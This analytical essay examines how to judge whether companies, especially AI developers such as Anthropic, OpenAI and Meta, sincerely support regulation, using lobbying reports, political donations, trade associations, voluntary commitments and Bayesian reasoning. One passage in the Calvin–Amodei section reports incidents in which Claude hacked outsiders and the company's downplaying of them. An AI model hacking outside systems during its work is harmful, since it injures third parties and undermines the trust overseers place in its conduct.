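Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby the federal government beyond a small threshold must report their lobbying every quarter. They estimate what they spent, name their lobbyists, and list the issues and bills they lobbied on, along with the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Companies and lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

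The company doesn't have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, which clause it wanted to change, which legislators it met or any text it drafted. It also doesn't break down its reported spending by bill, so a company that spent $1 million and listed ten bills might have spent nearly all of the money on one. Trade associations file their own reports, which don't identify which member asked for what.

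States set their own lobbying rules, some of which make more information public than federal rules do. In California, companies can register a position on a bill with the legislature. On SB 1047, Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta registered "Concerns", and Anthropic at first registered "Support If Amended". These positions are more useful for judging a company's sincerity than a federal report that it spent $1 million on "issues related to artificial intelligence".

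A company that wanted to disclose its lobbying fully would publish:

- its position on each bill, including the clauses it wants to add, change or remove
- the letters, briefing papers and draft text that it gives to officials, either immediately or after a short fixed delay
- the same information for state and foreign governments
- the trade associations it pays, the amounts, and any bill on which it disagrees with them
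- its donations to political groups, including non-profits that don't have to name their donors

The company could still leave out an embarrassing letter. An outside auditor with access to its lobbyists' calendars and emails would make that harder.

### ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax

ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax for more than a decade. Rex Tillerson, then its chief executive, endorsed the idea shortly before Barack Obama took office in January 2009. According to Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, Tillerson presented the tax as an alternative to the stricter system of tradable emission permits that Obama planned. In 2013, after Congress had failed to pass a permit system, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time.

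In May 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative journalism unit, posed as recruitment consultants and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but supporting one "gives us a talking point". He agreed when asked whether Exxon had calculated that the tax would never happen. He also described lobbying senators to shrink President Biden's infrastructure plan, so that it would lose its climate measures and the corporate tax rises that would pay for them.

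Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the company was "deeply apologetic", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ExxonMobil CEO apologizes for lobbyist's comments on US climate legislation* (2021). In a longer statement, *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*, Woods called the recorded comments "disturbing and inaccurate". A spokesman told Unearthed that McCoy had not helped to develop the company's policies. The spokesman also said that Exxon had publicly opposed the corporate tax rises. Its lobbying on those tax rises therefore seems to have matched its stated position.

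Exxon's lobbying reports also suggest that it put little effort into the carbon tax. They are useful evidence because a lobbyist who thinks he is talking to a recruiter may exaggerate his cunning. The House Oversight Committee's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021) counted one instance of lobbying each time the company or an outside firm named a bill in a quarterly report. Exxon had 3,292 instances from 2011 to 2021, of which 18, or 0.55%, concerned carbon pricing. By contrast, 344 of its 565 reports mentioned taxes.

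These counts have weaknesses. Democratic staff wrote the memo, and an instance could be one phone call or three months of work. Congress considered few carbon-pricing bills in that decade, so even an enthusiastic supporter would have had little to lobby on. The committee also found that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had not lobbied on carbon-pricing bills, but the association had endorsed carbon pricing only that March. The reports don't record positions, so it's unclear from them whether Exxon supported the bills in its 18 instances.

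In 2018, Exxon pledged $1 million to a group campaigning for a carbon tax, less than 1% of the $119 million it spent on federal lobbying from 2011 to 2021.

McCoy's pessimism about the tax makes Exxon's support cheap, though not necessarily insincere, since people often support policies they expect to fail. Suppose a carbon tax would cost a company $2 billion and the company thinks it has a 1% chance of passing. Even if the tax had no chance without the company's endorsement, the endorsement would have an expected cost of only $20 million, and a better reputation could easily be worth more than that. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be $1 billion. Outsiders rarely know what chance a company gives a bill, so the recording is valuable for revealing one lobbyist's estimate.

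McCoy also nodded when the reporter asked whether the talking point made it easier to oppose tougher rules. This is the stronger evidence against Exxon, because it suggests the endorsement had a use that depended on the tax not passing. Together, the recording and Tillerson's retreat in 2013 make self-serving support the more likely explanation, although Exxon still denies it.

### Scoring what companies lobby for

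InfluenceMap, a London think tank, tries to measure what quarterly reports omit. Its analysts collect a company's statements, consultation responses, regulatory filings and reported lobbying. They score each piece on a five-point scale from strong support for climate policy to strong opposition, using the recommendations of the United Nations' climate science panel as a benchmark. The company's overall score, out of 100, is a weighted average of these scores.

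The analysts score trade associations in the same way and count those scores towards their members' grades, giving more weight to closer ties such as a seat on the board. Suppose a company scores 80 on its own lobbying, sits on the board of an association that scores 30, and is an ordinary member of another that scores 50. If the board seat counts double, its associations average about 37. A company that leaves its opposition to an association will therefore get a worse grade than its own statements would earn. InfluenceMap also measures how actively each company lobbies, which distinguishes a company that lobbies little from one that lobbies often but takes mixed positions.

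InfluenceMap found in 2022 that the investments and lobbying of five oil companies (BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies) did not match their climate claims, as Common Dreams (2022) reported. About 60% of the companies' public messages in 2021 contained a green claim, but they planned to put only about 12% of their 2022 capital spending into low-carbon activities. That comparison concerns advertising and investment more than lobbying, but it also checks what a company says against what it does.

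The closest equivalents for AI track political spending rather than policy positions. White's *Tech Influence Watch* tracks political contributions from AI and cryptocurrency companies and people associated with them, which had reached $526.6 million for the 2026 elections. The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) scores large listed companies on how openly they report political spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, scored 97.1 in an earlier edition, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A company that reports its political spending properly can score high on that index even if it lobbies against every AI bill.

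An AI version of InfluenceMap would need a different benchmark, because no scientific panel has set out what AI law should contain. Analysts who favour licensing would score a company differently from analysts who prefer lawsuits. Analysts could avoid this problem by scoring only whether each company's public position on a bill matches its letters, its draft amendments and its trade associations' positions.

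### What AI companies spent on lobbying in 2026

The table's first-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), as published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight. The half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Dashes mean that these sources give no figure.

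| Company | January–March 2026 | January–June 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | – | $26.3 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | About $6.5 million | $13.1 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $5 million | $9.4 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $3.5 million | – |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $2.2 million | – |
| X, the social network that merged with xAI | $0.2 million | – | – |

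Anthropic's lobbying spending had nearly tripled from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Their combined $3.17 million for the second quarter was a record, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). But together they spent less in six months than Meta did in three months. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

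Much of this money is spent on issues other than AI safety. Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobby on privacy, competition and tax. Digi.no, citing the Financial Times, said that AI companies were trying to limit regulation and influence rules on data centres and the control of advanced models. By October, antitrust had also become a lobbying subject, which matters to any developer that wants to agree with its competitors to slow down.

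The spending totals don't show which side a company was on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although POGO noted in the same article that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic's $3.5 million could have paid for lobbying to strengthen a bill, to weaken it, or to strengthen some clauses and weaken others. The company's leaked draft bill revealed far more about what Anthropic was asking for than its quarterly reports did.

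### Election money from OpenAI's president

AI companies and their executives also spend money to influence elections. Much of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a non-profit can give to one without naming its own donors.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Gizmodo found in federal records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025.

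OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave as individuals. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), the company said it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, had no employee-funded political committee, and neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. It promised to be open about any change in this approach.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) nevertheless named OpenAI among the companies and individuals that gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and non-profits. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI gave to a non-profit, which its statement doesn't rule out. Alternatively, the Center may have counted Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

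Brockman gave his own money, so the gift shows what he was willing to pay for, and OpenAI's board may not have agreed with him. But the company can still benefit, because legislators who know that OpenAI's president can finance a campaign against them may listen more carefully to its lobbyists.

Some of OpenAI's staff were unhappy about the company's connection to Leading the Future. Inc. (2026) reported that employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the group at a meeting in May, and that some donated to the other side.

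OpenAI said in its statement that no outside group represented its views, but it did not name any policy on which it disagreed with Leading the Future. The two largely agree on preemption, since OpenAI also asks Congress in its blueprint to displace state laws on frontier safety. Their positions on state safety laws are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says it supports "strong safety standards", while its president helped finance a network that spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI could have shown that it disagreed by criticising that campaign, though this would have been difficult because it meant contradicting its own president.

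### Anthropic's gifts and the opposing network

Public First, the main network opposing Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, saying it wanted to support transparency rules and to oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, and said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate.

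That restriction may make little difference. Suppose a group has $20 million from a restricted donor and $20 million from others, and wants to spend $15 million on elections. It can use the unrestricted money for elections and the restricted money for everything else, so the restriction doesn't change what it spends. Public First Action had other money to use. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

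Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. The super PAC can spend that money on candidates.

Anthropic's donations match its public support for regulation, and it announced the amounts and conditions even though the law would have let it give anonymously. This is good evidence of openness but weaker evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could expect the announcements to improve its reputation. Helping to defeat candidates backed by Leading the Future would also weaken that network, whose donors include a competitor's president.

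### Final election spending

Leading the Future's network spent $36.0 million on federal races and Public First's spent $26.8 million, according to *AI & data centers*, PaidForPolitics' tally of official filings up to 11 November 2026. More than a third of the combined total went to Bores's primary in New York, where Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

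The first figure may be too low. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, but PaidForPolitics counts only $2.3 million, from one of them. White's tracker showed $79 million for all AI super PACs, about $16 million more than PaidForPolitics counts for the two networks combined.

Leading the Future's campaigns were also hard for voters to interpret. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that one of the network's online advertisements praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The Intercept found that the network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).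 A watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Meta used company money to fund two super PACs, the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate group for California, which it announced in August and September 2025. It was expected to put tens of millions of dollars into each. Both were meant for state politics, so the federal totals above leave out most of their spending. No final 2026 total is on record for them.

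| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | Their own |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, barred from election use | The company's |
| Dario Amodei | A super PAC that supports AI safeguards | $1 million | His own |
| Meta | Its own state-level groups | Tens of millions expected for each | The company's |
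| Google's political committee | Candidates' campaigns | $893,000 | Employees' |
| Microsoft's political committee | Candidates' campaigns | $587,000 | Employees' |
| Anthropic's political committee | Candidates' campaigns | $62,000 | Employees' |

American companies can't give their own money to candidates for federal office, so they set up committees that collect donations from employees. These committees support candidates for many reasons, so their gifts are poor evidence of a company's position on AI. Elon Musk is a large political donor, but there is no record of xAI itself paying for a group that campaigns on AI rules.

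Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. He said this after the money had produced a public backlash, so it is weak evidence that he objected to it earlier.

### What the trade associations asked for

A company can praise regulation while its trade association lobbies against a bill. Three associations opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association represents Google and Meta, the AI Alliance represents Meta, and Tech:NYC represents Google, Meta and Microsoft.

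Google and Meta show little mismatch here. Google publicly favours a light federal framework that displaces state laws, and Meta also supports preemption, so both would have had reason to oppose a New York law under their own names. Microsoft's position is harder to reconcile with that of its association, Tech:NYC, because the federal licensing Microsoft proposed in 2023 would have been a much heavier burden than the RAISE Act's safety plans and incident reports. Microsoft may prefer federal rules, but it could remove the doubt by saying whether it agreed with Tech:NYC.

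Trade associations often take positions that their most worried members can accept, and a member that disagrees may stay for help on unrelated issues such as tax. But it can easily state its disagreement in public. If it keeps paying dues and stays silent, legislators can reasonably assume that it doesn't object very much.

Anthropic opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, although several technology associations supported preemption. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, publicly criticised New York's RAISE Act that year, and Anthropic later said it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states. The two statements are compatible because New York's governor had signed a milder version of the act between them. Both were public, so legislators could compare them.

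### Private requests that became public

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is an older example of a gap between public and private positions. In a paper it gave European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as "high-risk" under the planned AI Act, a label that would have brought stricter duties. *Time* magazine obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI said that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the Act's aims. A company can want licences for future models and fewer duties for current ones without contradiction, but the public heard only about the licences until *Time* published the paper.

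Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobbied against the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and seem to have avoided opposing those rules in public.

Similarly, Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than the company's public statements had implied, and it too became public only because journalists obtained it. The public doesn't know how many other private requests either company has made. OpenAI supported SB 3444 openly, so that support counts against the company on liability but not on disclosure.

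### What each company publishes voluntarily

Anthropic announces its largest political gifts and has published a detailed policy framework, but it has not published its draft bill. It could easily release the revised version when it sends the text to Congress.

OpenAI has published a legislative blueprint and, in June, a statement on political giving. The statement would be more informative if it covered donations to non-profits and trade associations, which are the easiest ways for a company to pay for lobbying without being named.

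Google, Microsoft and Meta publish their policies on political spending and lists of the trade associations they belong to. Outsiders can use these to find a mismatch such as Microsoft's, but only after working out each association's position on each bill. There is no record of any of the three publishing a comparison of its own positions on AI with those of its associations.

xAI has published nothing comparable on record. Musk states his opinions about AI law constantly and in public, but that is no substitute for disclosing what his company's lobbyists request.

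## Combining the tests into a judgement of one firm

A company's record usually contains evidence both for and against its sincerity. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and later gave Congress a draft bill that would have displaced much of it. To combine such evidence, we can ask how much more likely a sincere company would be than a self-serving one to take each action.

Suppose we put the chance that a company is sincere at 25%. It then does something that 60% of sincere companies and 20% of self-serving ones would do. Out of 100 companies like this one, 25 would be sincere, and 15 of those would do it. Of the 75 self-serving companies, 15 would do it too. So half of the companies that do it are sincere, and our estimate rises to 50%.

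Now the company does something that 20% of sincere companies and 60% of self-serving ones would do. Of the 30 companies still in the example, three sincere ones and nine self-serving ones do it. Three out of twelve is 25%, so the probability that the company is sincere is back to its starting value.

Working with odds makes this quicker:

new odds = old odds × (share of sincere companies that would act ÷ share of self-serving companies that would act)

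A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. The favourable action has a ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3, which makes the odds even. The contrary action has a ratio of ⅓, which brings them back to 1 to 3. An action that both kinds of company are equally likely to take has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however much it costs.

Inaction is also evidence, but it is usually weaker than action. In the example, 40% of sincere companies and 80% of self-serving ones would not take the favourable action. If a company does not take it, the ratio is ½ and our estimate of the probability that the company is sincere falls from 25% to about 14%.

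Nobody can count how many sincere companies would do a given thing, so these percentages are always guesses. The conduct of known opponents of regulation helps us estimate the self-serving share. If a company that openly fights AI laws also publishes a safety policy, the ratio for publishing one can't be much above 1.

### Four common errors

Observers often count one decision several times. A company that decides to back a bill may issue a press release, send a witness to a hearing and buy advertisements. Someone who gave each of these a ratio of 3 would raise the estimate from 25% to 90% because of a single decision. Observers can multiply the ratios only when the later action provides information they couldn't have predicted from the earlier one.

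It is also easy to pick only the actions that suit an argument. A self-serving company with ten chances to take an action like the favourable one above will take about two. An admirer who lists only those two would estimate a 75% chance that the company is sincere, when the chance based on the full record, including the eight refusals, is about 1%. A sincere company would refuse about four of the ten, and a critic who lists only those refusals would estimate a 2% chance of sincerity, when the chance based on the full record is 94%.

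*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) criticized the company by contrasting its opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement of the much weaker SB 53. The contrast is less striking once we include Anthropic's later letter on SB 1047, which said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A company's size matters because the same sum can be a sacrifice for one firm and trivial for another. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the $40 million it gave to Public First Action is about five hours' revenue. For a company that brings in $100 million a year, it would be nearly five months' revenue. Large companies also make more decisions, so both their admirers and their critics can find many examples to cite.

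A change of mind is weaker evidence of bad faith than people tend to assume, because sincere companies change their minds too, especially about a technology that changes this quickly. If 40% of sincere companies and 50% of self-serving ones would drop a certain promise within three years, dropping it should lower the estimated chance that the company is sincere only from 25% to 21%. The change counts more against the company if nothing new had happened to justify it, or if the promise was about to become expensive to keep.

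### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, unhappy with Anthropic's reply to criticism of its leaked draft, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He listed nine things that troubled him about Anthropic. Two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered publicly with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer.

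Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, set out both lists. The table sorts them by what they are evidence of.

| Bears on | Calvin's list | Amodei's list |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | A second, weaker safety framework for legal compliance; a letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude; the leaked draft bill | Work on SB 53 and other state laws; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; support for export controls |
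| Product safety | Dropping the promise to pause | Strict biological safeguards; holding back Mythos; long safety reports and system cards |
| Neither | A team designing its own chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research; the comment "you can't do safety from second place" | The clash with the Pentagon; refusing to sell to companies based in China; giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

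Some of these placings are debatable. Refusing Chinese customers could count as product safety, because it keeps the models from some people who might misuse them. Calvin could also object that a company racing to automate AI research is adding to the danger it wants governments to control. But the company's research spending barely helps predict whether it would support a common speed limit, because even a company that would happily obey one has a reason to keep up with its competitors until the limit exists.

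Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list (the chips, the computing deals, Claude's share of the work and the research spending) ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. They are also close to being a single decision to stay at the frontier, so counting them as four would be the first of the errors above.

Amodei's list also has irrelevant items. If the 5% gift is a share of the whole company, it was worth about $66 billion on 30 November, far more than anything else he mentioned. It may do a great deal of good, but a company that opposed every AI law could make the same gift, and might also quarrel with the Pentagon.

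#### The items that bear on regulation

That leaves three items on each side. The SB 53 endorsement is modest evidence of sincerity, for the reasons given earlier. Amodei added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, and that other parties had limited its strength.

The policy essay and the leaked draft largely offset each other as evidence, because Anthropic based the draft on the essay's proposals. Amodei took credit for the public essay, and Calvin blamed Anthropic for the private draft. Where the two differ, the draft is better evidence because Congress could have enacted it.

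Export controls keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers, some of which compete closely with Anthropic. Constantin noted that Anthropic itself had said in October a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A self-serving company in Anthropic's position would probably support the controls too. But Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI no longer supported them, so not every American developer thinks the gain justifies the effort.

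Calvin said that Anthropic's compliance framework contained nothing binding on models the company uses internally. This complaint is serious because SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own published commitments. A developer that puts its stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, and weaker ones in its compliance framework, limits what the state can enforce. Amodei defended Anthropic's approach as necessary flexibility. Lawyers at a sincere company might well recommend the same arrangement, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic.

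Anthropic wrote in its letter to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than of the model's goals. The company later walked this back. Legislators rely on developers for the facts about such incidents, and a developer that plays one down weakens the case for the law it says it wants. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the "second place" comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them.

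The two lists are therefore roughly balanced on support for regulation. Amodei claimed that his list far outweighed Calvin's, and he may be right about product safety. He said that Anthropic had the first Mythos-class models in February and did not release them generally until June, giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But as noted earlier, Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to sell them sooner.

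Expensive safeguards also give a company a commercial reason to want regulation. Amodei said that Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. A law requiring all AI developers to use such filters would remove that disadvantage.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

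A developer's promises about its own conduct are easier to check than its motives. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting their limitations.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

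| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

xAI never signed, so it has no score.

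The order of the top four companies means little, because each is only one indicator ahead of the next and the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions. The study also measures what companies published, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights may have precautions that they chose not to describe.

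Some points were also easy to get. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

A high score is weak evidence that a company supports regulation. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code, yet it met two-thirds of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest and later backed a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits over catastrophes.

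Whether a company has shared non-public information with the government is more informative than its total. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. A company that wanted to keep officials ignorant would have avoided such an agreement, though a company that signed one could also expect to learn something useful from the tests.

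### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that its models' risks were under control. It removed that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, citing competitive pressure. Amodei told Calvin in October that the company needed the flexibility.

The argument has some force, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers without making anyone safer, as in the earlier example of a six-week delay.

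Critics thought the change showed that the promise had meant little. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She added that its policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbot could already do. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about.

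AI companies often excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) replied that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By this standard, a company that gives up its promise to pause should campaign harder for a law that would make everyone pause.

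Anthropic has done some of that, most clearly by proposing a legal waiting period in November, but the draft it gave Congress earlier in the year did not include one. The dropped promise is therefore good evidence that Anthropic may not keep its voluntary commitments under competition, which if anything strengthens the case for passing a law. It is only weak evidence about whether Anthropic would support one.

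### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had to describe its business and risks in a prospectus, which it published on 26 October. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it shows what the company expects more reliably than a blog post does.

Anthropic told investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that it would probably continue to do so. Lansing also quoted the company as saying that the measures it wanted would apply to Anthropic and could affect when it released new models. Anthropic added that regulators had already used its disclosures as a reason to examine it more closely than less open competitors.

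Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. These disputes are better evidence of a real cost than the warnings are, although they may have causes other than Anthropic's views on regulation.

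We shouldn't give Anthropic much credit for the warnings themselves. Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in a prospectus, because leaving one out is dangerous and including it does them little harm. A self-serving company that had campaigned for regulation would have written much the same warnings.

Mowshowitz reported that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The waiting period that Amodei proposed a month later would slow this work. The proposal therefore puts something valuable to Anthropic at stake, though its rivals would have to wait too.

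Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic had presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. But in November it delayed its next model alone. Either Anthropic was willing to give up more than it had told investors, or the delay cost it too little to matter to them.

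The stock market listing could change what Anthropic wants, but outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, even though Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, predicted that shareholders would now come first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its stated public purpose against profit. The founders can therefore keep supporting regulation at the shareholders' expense, and it will be harder for them to blame the shareholders if they stop.

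### A rough estimate for Anthropic

The table gives a ratio for Anthropic's record on each of the four tests. The ratios are rough guesses, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others.

| Test | Main evidence for sincerity | Main evidence against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | SB 53 endorsement; METR staff inside the company | Leaked draft; compliance framework | 1.0 |
| Liability | Rejecting safe harbours | No endorsement of the CLAIM Act | 1.2 |
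| Delay | November delay and staff transfers | Dropped promise to pause | 1.5 |
| Disclosure | Publicly announced gifts | Letter to Congress | 1.0 |

The leaked draft could also count against Anthropic on disclosure, but it already appears under enforcement.

Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.8. Someone who began by thinking there was a 25% chance that Anthropic is sincere would end at about 38%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 64%. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether Anthropic is probably sincere.

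The November measures affect the result most. If Anthropic's records showed that it would have waited until January anyway, the ratio for delay might fall to 1, and the person who began at 25% would end at only 29%. If they showed that Anthropic had given up a training run it was ready to start, the ratio might be 3, and the same person would end at 55%. Seeing those records could therefore resolve more of the disagreement than adding anything to Calvin's or Amodei's list.

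### Explaining every sacrifice as long-run self-interest

A determined sceptic can reject all of this evidence, because any costly action might eventually benefit the company. Supporting regulation may attract safety-minded researchers and nervous customers, and it may persuade legislators to let the company help write the rules. Amodei conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list.

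Several writers have described how this could work for Anthropic. Lansing argued that openness about danger makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race, even if its concern was genuine. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, counted the policy influence that commercial success brings as an argument for the company's approach. On that view, selling more models and shaping the law support each other.

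The sceptic is right that no single action can rule out a hidden benefit. But if long-run self-interest would explain both an endorsement and a refusal, we can't use it to predict which the company will choose next. The explanation is useful only if it names the benefit, because we can then ask what the company will do when that benefit disappears.

Suppose campaigning for a strict law costs a developer $300 million a year and brings it recruits and customer trust worth $400 million a year. The campaign is profitable, so a sincere developer and a self-serving one would both run it. Then the developer's main competitors endorse the law. Supporting it no longer sets the developer apart, and the benefit falls to $150 million a year. A self-serving developer should now stop campaigning, while a sincere one should continue if it values the public result enough to accept the $150 million annual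 loss.

Past cases suggest that this kind of prediction can work. DuPont's support for protecting the ozone layer weakened when governments considered limiting the substitutes it planned to sell, and someone who had studied its commercial interests could have predicted this. The four carmakers, by contrast, signed binding contracts with California after their agreement had become more expensive.

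Legislators may be able to rely on a company's support for a while even if self-interest explains it completely. A developer that supports safety laws because it needs safety-minded researchers will keep supporting them for as long as it needs those researchers. Legislators then have to judge how long that need will last, which is often easier than judging whether an executive is sincere.

A harder case is a company that honestly believes its success is good for the world. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), Thompson argued that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Such a company could in good faith campaign for rules that preserve its lead and oppose rules that would end it. By the definition used here, its support for the first kind of rule would be self-serving if it lasted only while the rule kept the company ahead,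 even if the company had good reasons for wanting to be ahead.

The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" suggests that Anthropic may reason this way. If so, it should become less keen on a waiting period that let its competitors catch up, or on any common limit that took effect while it was behind. If OpenAI or Google overtook Anthropic, and Anthropic still campaigned for a rule that would keep it in second place, neither commercial self-interest nor a belief in its own importance would easily explain the campaign.
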